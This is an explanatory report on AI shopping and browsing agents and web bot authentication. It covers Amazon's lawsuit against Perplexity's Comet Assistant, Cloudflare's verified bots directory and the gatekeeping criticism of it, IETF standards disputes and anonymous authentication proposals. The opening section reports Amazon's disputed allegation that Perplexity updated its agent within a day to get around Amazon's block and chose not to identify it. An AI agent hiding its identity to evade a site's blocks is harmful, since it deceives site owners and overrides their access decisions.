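Publishers were suing Perplexity before Cloudflare tested it. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued in October 2024 over what they called "content kleptocracy", Harrison reports. Amazon's case against Perplexity deals more directly with how an agent identifies itself.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns Comet, a browser that Perplexity released in 2025, and its optional Assistant, which can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that the Assistant wasn't allowed in its store. It wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the user agent string, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to make that change. Amazon's complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours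 to get around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string in response.

In a letter of 31 October, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop (Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying". Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising.

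Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026, barring Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordering it to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal. In April, the Knight Institute and two civil liberties groups filed a brief warning that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research that rely on automated tools, according to the Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

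On 4 August 2026, the court cancelled the order. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that the hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, which means entering it. Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. It was also reluctant to read a criminal law so broadly that ordinary users might be liable for helping Perplexity.

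This supports the comparison with a browser, but only for software built like Comet. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) likewise describes the ruling as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine. The requests in Cloudflare's test came from remote computers, so the same reasoning might not protect Perplexity. Smith limited the decision to the evidence before the court and left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that would count as access. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

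On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, this time relying on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. If Amazon proves this, it may be able to reopen the question of access, because the ruling depended on the evidence about how Comet works.

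Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse agent the evening before, objecting among other things that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. The signed Muse requests that DataDome noticed began about three weeks later, which may be a coincidence. Signatures would address only the objection about identification, since Amazon has also asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse.

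## Does Cloudflare become the authority on which agents may use the web?

Amazon went to court to keep Perplexity's agent out of one store, whereas Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots on its own authority. That list affects a large share of the web, and several critics think no single company should have that power.

### How a bot gets onto Cloudflare's list, and off it

When Cloudflare introduced signed agents in August 2025, it required that end users rather than a single company direct the agent, that the agent's infrastructure sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and that the agent follow Cloudflare's policy. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Cloudflare's own remote browser service, Browser Rendering.

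The separate category lasted less than a year. Cloudflare merged it into verified bots on 1 July 2026, according to that day's version of its documentation, *Verified bots* (2026). A label now records whether one operator controls the bot ("direct") or many end users do ("intermediary").

Cloudflare's current *Verified bots* page sets two requirements. A bot must identify itself honestly, which it can do with a signature, a published list of IP addresses or reverse DNS. It must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping to a reasonable request rate. The robots.txt rule applies even to agents that fetch pages at a user's request. Perplexity had argued that such fetches should be exempt.

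To apply, an operator fills in a form stating what the bot does, how it uses what it reads and who runs it. Until August 2026 Cloudflare's staff judged every application by hand, and operators complained that the process was a "black box". Laxman writes in *BotBase for Operators*, Cloudflare's announcement of a new system, that applications had grown about sevenfold since 2023. Software now checks whether the bot duplicates an existing entry, whether its user agent string is distinctive and whether its proof of identity works. Bots that pass can enter the directory immediately, and staff review the others. Rejected applicants get a reason and can try again. These checks mostly establish identity, so the rule about good behaviour matters more after a bot has been admitted.

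Cloudflare's older rules, the *Verified Bots Policy*, also required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that it would appear in Cloudflare's sampled data. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) complained about such thresholds and said Cloudflare delisted bots when their traffic dropped off and relisted them when it returned. The current page mentions neither practice, so small agents seem to have an easier time than in 2025.

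Cloudflare can remove a bot if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose, if it has unpatched security flaws, or if it shares its listed IP addresses with other services. The current page adds a penalty that wasn't in the July version. Cloudflare may remove verified status from every bot an organisation runs if the organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, or follows them with one bot while breaking them with another. The page doesn't describe an appeal process.

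### One agent, three visits

Suppose a developer working alone runs PantryBot, an invented agent that compares grocery prices for a few hundred users. It makes 400 requests a day, signs them all and publishes its key at pantrybot.example.

The first shop PantryBot visits checks signatures itself. Its server fetches the key from pantrybot.example and verifies the signature, much as Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* describes for OpenAI's agent. The shop has never heard of PantryBot, but it can let the bot in without the developer having to apply to anyone, and slow it down later if it requests too many pages.

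The second shop uses Cloudflare, and the developer hasn't registered PantryBot's key there. PantryBot's signature is just as valid here, but Cloudflare relies on registered keys, so the agent faces the tests that verified bots skip. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026), unverified bots stay blocked by default. That seems to conflict with the August 2026 default for new sites, which blocks no category of AI bot, so whether PantryBot gets through probably depends on which protections the shop has switched on.

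The developer then registers PantryBot as an agent and an intermediary, and Cloudflare adds it to the directory. When PantryBot returns to the second shop, Cloudflare recognises its signature and allows or blocks it according to the owner's setting for agents.

Only the directory entry changed between the last two visits. Under the older rules, PantryBot couldn't have had an entry because it made only 400 requests a day. The developer could have skipped the form by running PantryBot on a listed service such as Browserbase, but sites might then see only Browserbase's identity, and she would depend on its standing with Cloudflare. Browserbase compares its signature to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many partners accept it.

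### The gatekeeper argument

In *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, the blogger positiveblue calls signed agents "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and the system "vendor approval not an internet protocol". Positiveblue says developers must "Get on their list or get treated like a trespasser".

The argument has four premises: Cloudflare stands in front of much of the web, most sites keep its default settings, its lists determine which bots get through, and it sells services to both agents and sites.

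About a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare, so its policies "become internet policy for a sizable portion of the web", as Hogg and Hwang (2025) write in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, a Tech Policy Press essay about its blocking of AI crawlers. They also say that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots, but this appears to be its share of the market for bot-protection software, which they cite earlier in the essay. The protocol is open, and other companies, such as DataDome, check the same signatures. Edge Network's *Verified AI agents* describes a similar service. However, an agent whose user wants something from a particular shop can't choose which network that shop uses.

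There is less evidence on defaults. Hogg and Hwang don't say how many owners change them, but few sites used robots.txt against AI crawlers, which suggests that many owners leave defaults alone. Laxman replies that the decision is "ultimately up to the individual site owner". The current defaults don't hurt agents much, though Cloudflare has changed them before and could do so again.

Being left off Cloudflare's lists can keep PantryBot out of a shop that would have welcomed it, though being listed won't get it into a shop that refuses agents. In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed a way for others to publish lists too. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes each list, or registry, as a plain text file containing the addresses of bots' key directories. Anyone can write and host one, such as a list of academic research bots, and a site can import several. Cloudflare publishes its own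 list in this format and released a demonstration for sites that run the Caddy web server.

Registries help sites that don't use Cloudflare more than they help agents trying to reach sites that do. Cloudflare said it was working to bring registries into its bot controls, but its documentation still directs operators to the application form. If none of the lists a site imported included PantryBot, the site would need another way to find the bot's key.

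On the conflict of interest, Cloudflare says openly that it serves both sides. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a Cloudflare post by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, says the company "sits in the middle of all of this by design". It sells sites tools to block or charge agents. It also offers agents remote browsers and, through the wallets that Cloudflare (2026) announced in August, payments and a verifiable identity. PPC Land also lists a pilot that began in July 2026 and gives OpenAI signals from Cloudflare's network. Hogg and Hwang ask whether a new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners would "conveniently end up on the block list".

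Galilee and colleagues say that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack" and that its own products get "no privileged path". The second claim has some support, because Cloudflare said in 2025 that it always gave its own Browser Rendering product a bot score of 1, which marks traffic as automated. But Cloudflare writes the policy, detects violations and decides on removals, so outsiders have little way to check whether it treats competitors fairly.

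Cloudflare decides which agents its customers can easily recognise. The critics are right that this is a lot of power for one company, but it is less than the power to decide which agents may use the web. Cloudflare's decisions matter more to a developer with an unknown agent than to OpenAI, whose agents site owners already know.

### The dispute inside the IETF

The IETF's bot authentication group discussed this danger before it had a charter. An early version of the charter, *DRAFT Charter*, said the new architecture "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of bots. The adopted charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, has the group consider the burden on bots and sites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". This wording is weaker because it calls for care in avoiding bottlenecks rather than ruling them out.

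Neither wording would have much effect on Cloudflare's directory. The protocol doesn't require anyone to consult a central list, so its design arguably has no bottleneck. The charter also excludes bots' reputations from the group's work, so the group won't set rules for how Cloudflare keeps a list of well-behaved bots.

Members have also disagreed about what the standard is for. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, sorts the possible uses by how controversial they are. Few people object to limiting bots that overload a site, or to checking whether a bot obeys robots.txt. The main dispute is about letting sites admit or refuse particular bots. Opponents fear that every bot might eventually have to authenticate, which would make it harder to launch new ones and could make some markets more centralised. Some also see bots as a check on powerful sites. Nottingham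 replies that some bots are themselves powerful, so it isn't clear which side the standard would favour.

Edge Network's sample code shows how the first fear could come true. It routes verified agents to a separate service, allows visitors that seem human and blocks the rest. A comment in the code describes the blocked visitors as "automation that refused to identify itself", but the protocol's draft says a missing signature is no evidence about the sender.

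The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to the power that signatures could give any site, rather than to Cloudflare's power in particular. Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (2026) reprints an essay by the EFF's Tori Noble, who warns that sites could use signatures to block "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid". She says the proposals would give sites "veto power over a wide range of important uses", including archiving, investigative journalism and accessibility tools. Noble supports the IETF group's work against bots that overload sites. Her objection would apply even if Cloudflare had no list, because any site could keep its own.

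Nottingham expects a second dispute over sites that show bots different content without their consent. Cloudflare is planning a tool for this, which Lee and Elmore describe in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* as an option that would feed unauthorised bots fake prices or inventory to spoil the data they collect. A shop that used it too broadly could give PantryBot's users false prices.

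Authentication also has advantages for small operators. Nottingham argues that an identity separate from the IP address would let bots on rented servers keep their reputation when they move, and put their operators on a more equal footing with those that own their infrastructure.

### Admitting bots without naming them

Some of these disputes would fade if a site could learn that a bot was acceptable without learning which bot it was. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way to do this. For PantryBot it would work roughly as follows:

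1. The developer registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets bots against a policy. The anchor might ask for a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor gives PantryBot an endorsement, which is a digital statement that the anchor has signed.
3. At a new site, PantryBot proves that it has a valid endorsement without showing it. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement while revealing nothing else.
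4. The site, or a service working with it, gives PantryBot a credential with a usage limit. The proof includes a code tied to that site or service and to the current period, so PantryBot can't use the same endorsement to collect a second credential until the period ends.
5. PantryBot presents the credential with its later requests, and the site can block it once it reaches the limit.

The credential shows the site which anchor vetted the bot, but it doesn't distinguish PantryBot from the anchor's other clients or link PantryBot's visits to each other. An IP address or browser fingerprint might still identify the bot. The table compares Nottingham's list of uses with what this system can do.

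| What a site wants to do | Is it contested? (Nottingham) | Does anonymous authentication allow it? (Rescorla and Barnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit bots that send too many requests | No | Yes |
| Control which bots get in | Yes | Yes for general conditions, mostly no for lists of named bots |
| Show bots different content | Probably, if the bot hasn't agreed | Possibly for bots as a group, generally not for one bot |
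| Audit a bot's behaviour | No | No |
| Separate bots from people in traffic statistics | No | Possibly, depending on how sites deploy it |
| Recognise services it has hired, such as uptime monitors | No, but it may be outside the charter | No |

Rescorla and Barnes leave out named lists to make it harder for sites to discriminate against individual bots. Leaving them out also rules out auditing, a practice hardly anyone objects to. A bot could get around its limit by registering several times if registration were cheap, and some kinds of abuse would be harder for sites to detect. The draft is at an early stage and has had no significant security analysis.

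The system would still need someone to decide which bots are acceptable. Rescorla and Barnes say that it would be best for bots to need only a few credentials, which is simplest if there are few anchors, and that a large content delivery network could run its own anchor. If Cloudflare ran one, it could refuse to endorse a bot, but it couldn't tell from a credential which endorsed bot was using it. The system is also less of a rival to Web Bot Auth than it looks, because Meunier co-wrote both the Web Bot Auth draft and the architecture that Rescorla and Barnes use.

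Cloudflare is working on a related idea for people and their agents, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). It announced PACT with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge on a privacy-first anti-bot*). Shopify helped develop the technology. A site that knows a customer from a login or past purchases could issue an anonymous token, which the customer's agent could present at other sites. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said in a statement carried by Pipeline that automated traffic was pushing sites towards paywalls, identity checks and invasive tracking, and that PACT could be a better solution.

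PACT was still a proposal when Search Engine Journal examined it, and nothing had been released for sites to try. The publication added that PACT would show whether a human was present, not whether an agent had permission to be there. In another article, it said Cloudflare would benefit by "gaining more control over the AI agent infrastructure". Search Engine Journal also noted that the company places its own network at the centre of the plan.

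Cloudflare writes in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that "No single gatekeeper should control participation," but admits that this is hard to achieve. Under the anonymous token system it already uses, sites can't report how reliable an issuer's tokens are, so new issuers struggle to build a reputation. Cloudflare also warns that sites might start to demand other proof, such as an Apple or Google account, which would shut out people who use less common systems. It proposes stopping if people can no longer reach the web with a device or browser they built themselves.

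### Reaching the user behind the agent

On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare announced a project that would tell sites more about their visitors. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by Bryan Becker, introduced the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition. According to Rijo, its central rule is that the relationship between users and sites, and each party's responsibility for security, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Sites should therefore be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who sends an agent, as they could if the user visited in person.

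Becker's argument concerns agents that run on remote computers, such as Meta's Muse. Suppose one Muse user keeps trying stolen passwords at a shop. If the shop can identify Muse but not the individual user, it has to put up with the abuse or block every customer who uses Muse. Cloudflare argues that blocking such services outright will stop being practical once most traffic comes from agents, but it doesn't say how much traffic comes from agents now or when they might become the majority.

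Its answer is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data, so it can stand for an account without naming the person. Cloudflare's July documentation had already described an experiment in forwarding information about an agent's end user to the site.

This seems to conflict with Cloudflare's statement in April that a person booking concert tickets and an assistant booking them for someone both "need anonymity." The two aims are compatible if each site receives a different code for the same user. A shop could then block an abusive customer without learning what that customer did elsewhere. If every site received the same code, the sites could combine their records, and a person might have less privacy using an agent than visiting without one.

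The coalition plans to take its work to the IETF, but the bot authentication group's charter excludes authenticating end users. The coalition would have to get that charter changed or find another group. When Rijo reported on the plan, Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members.
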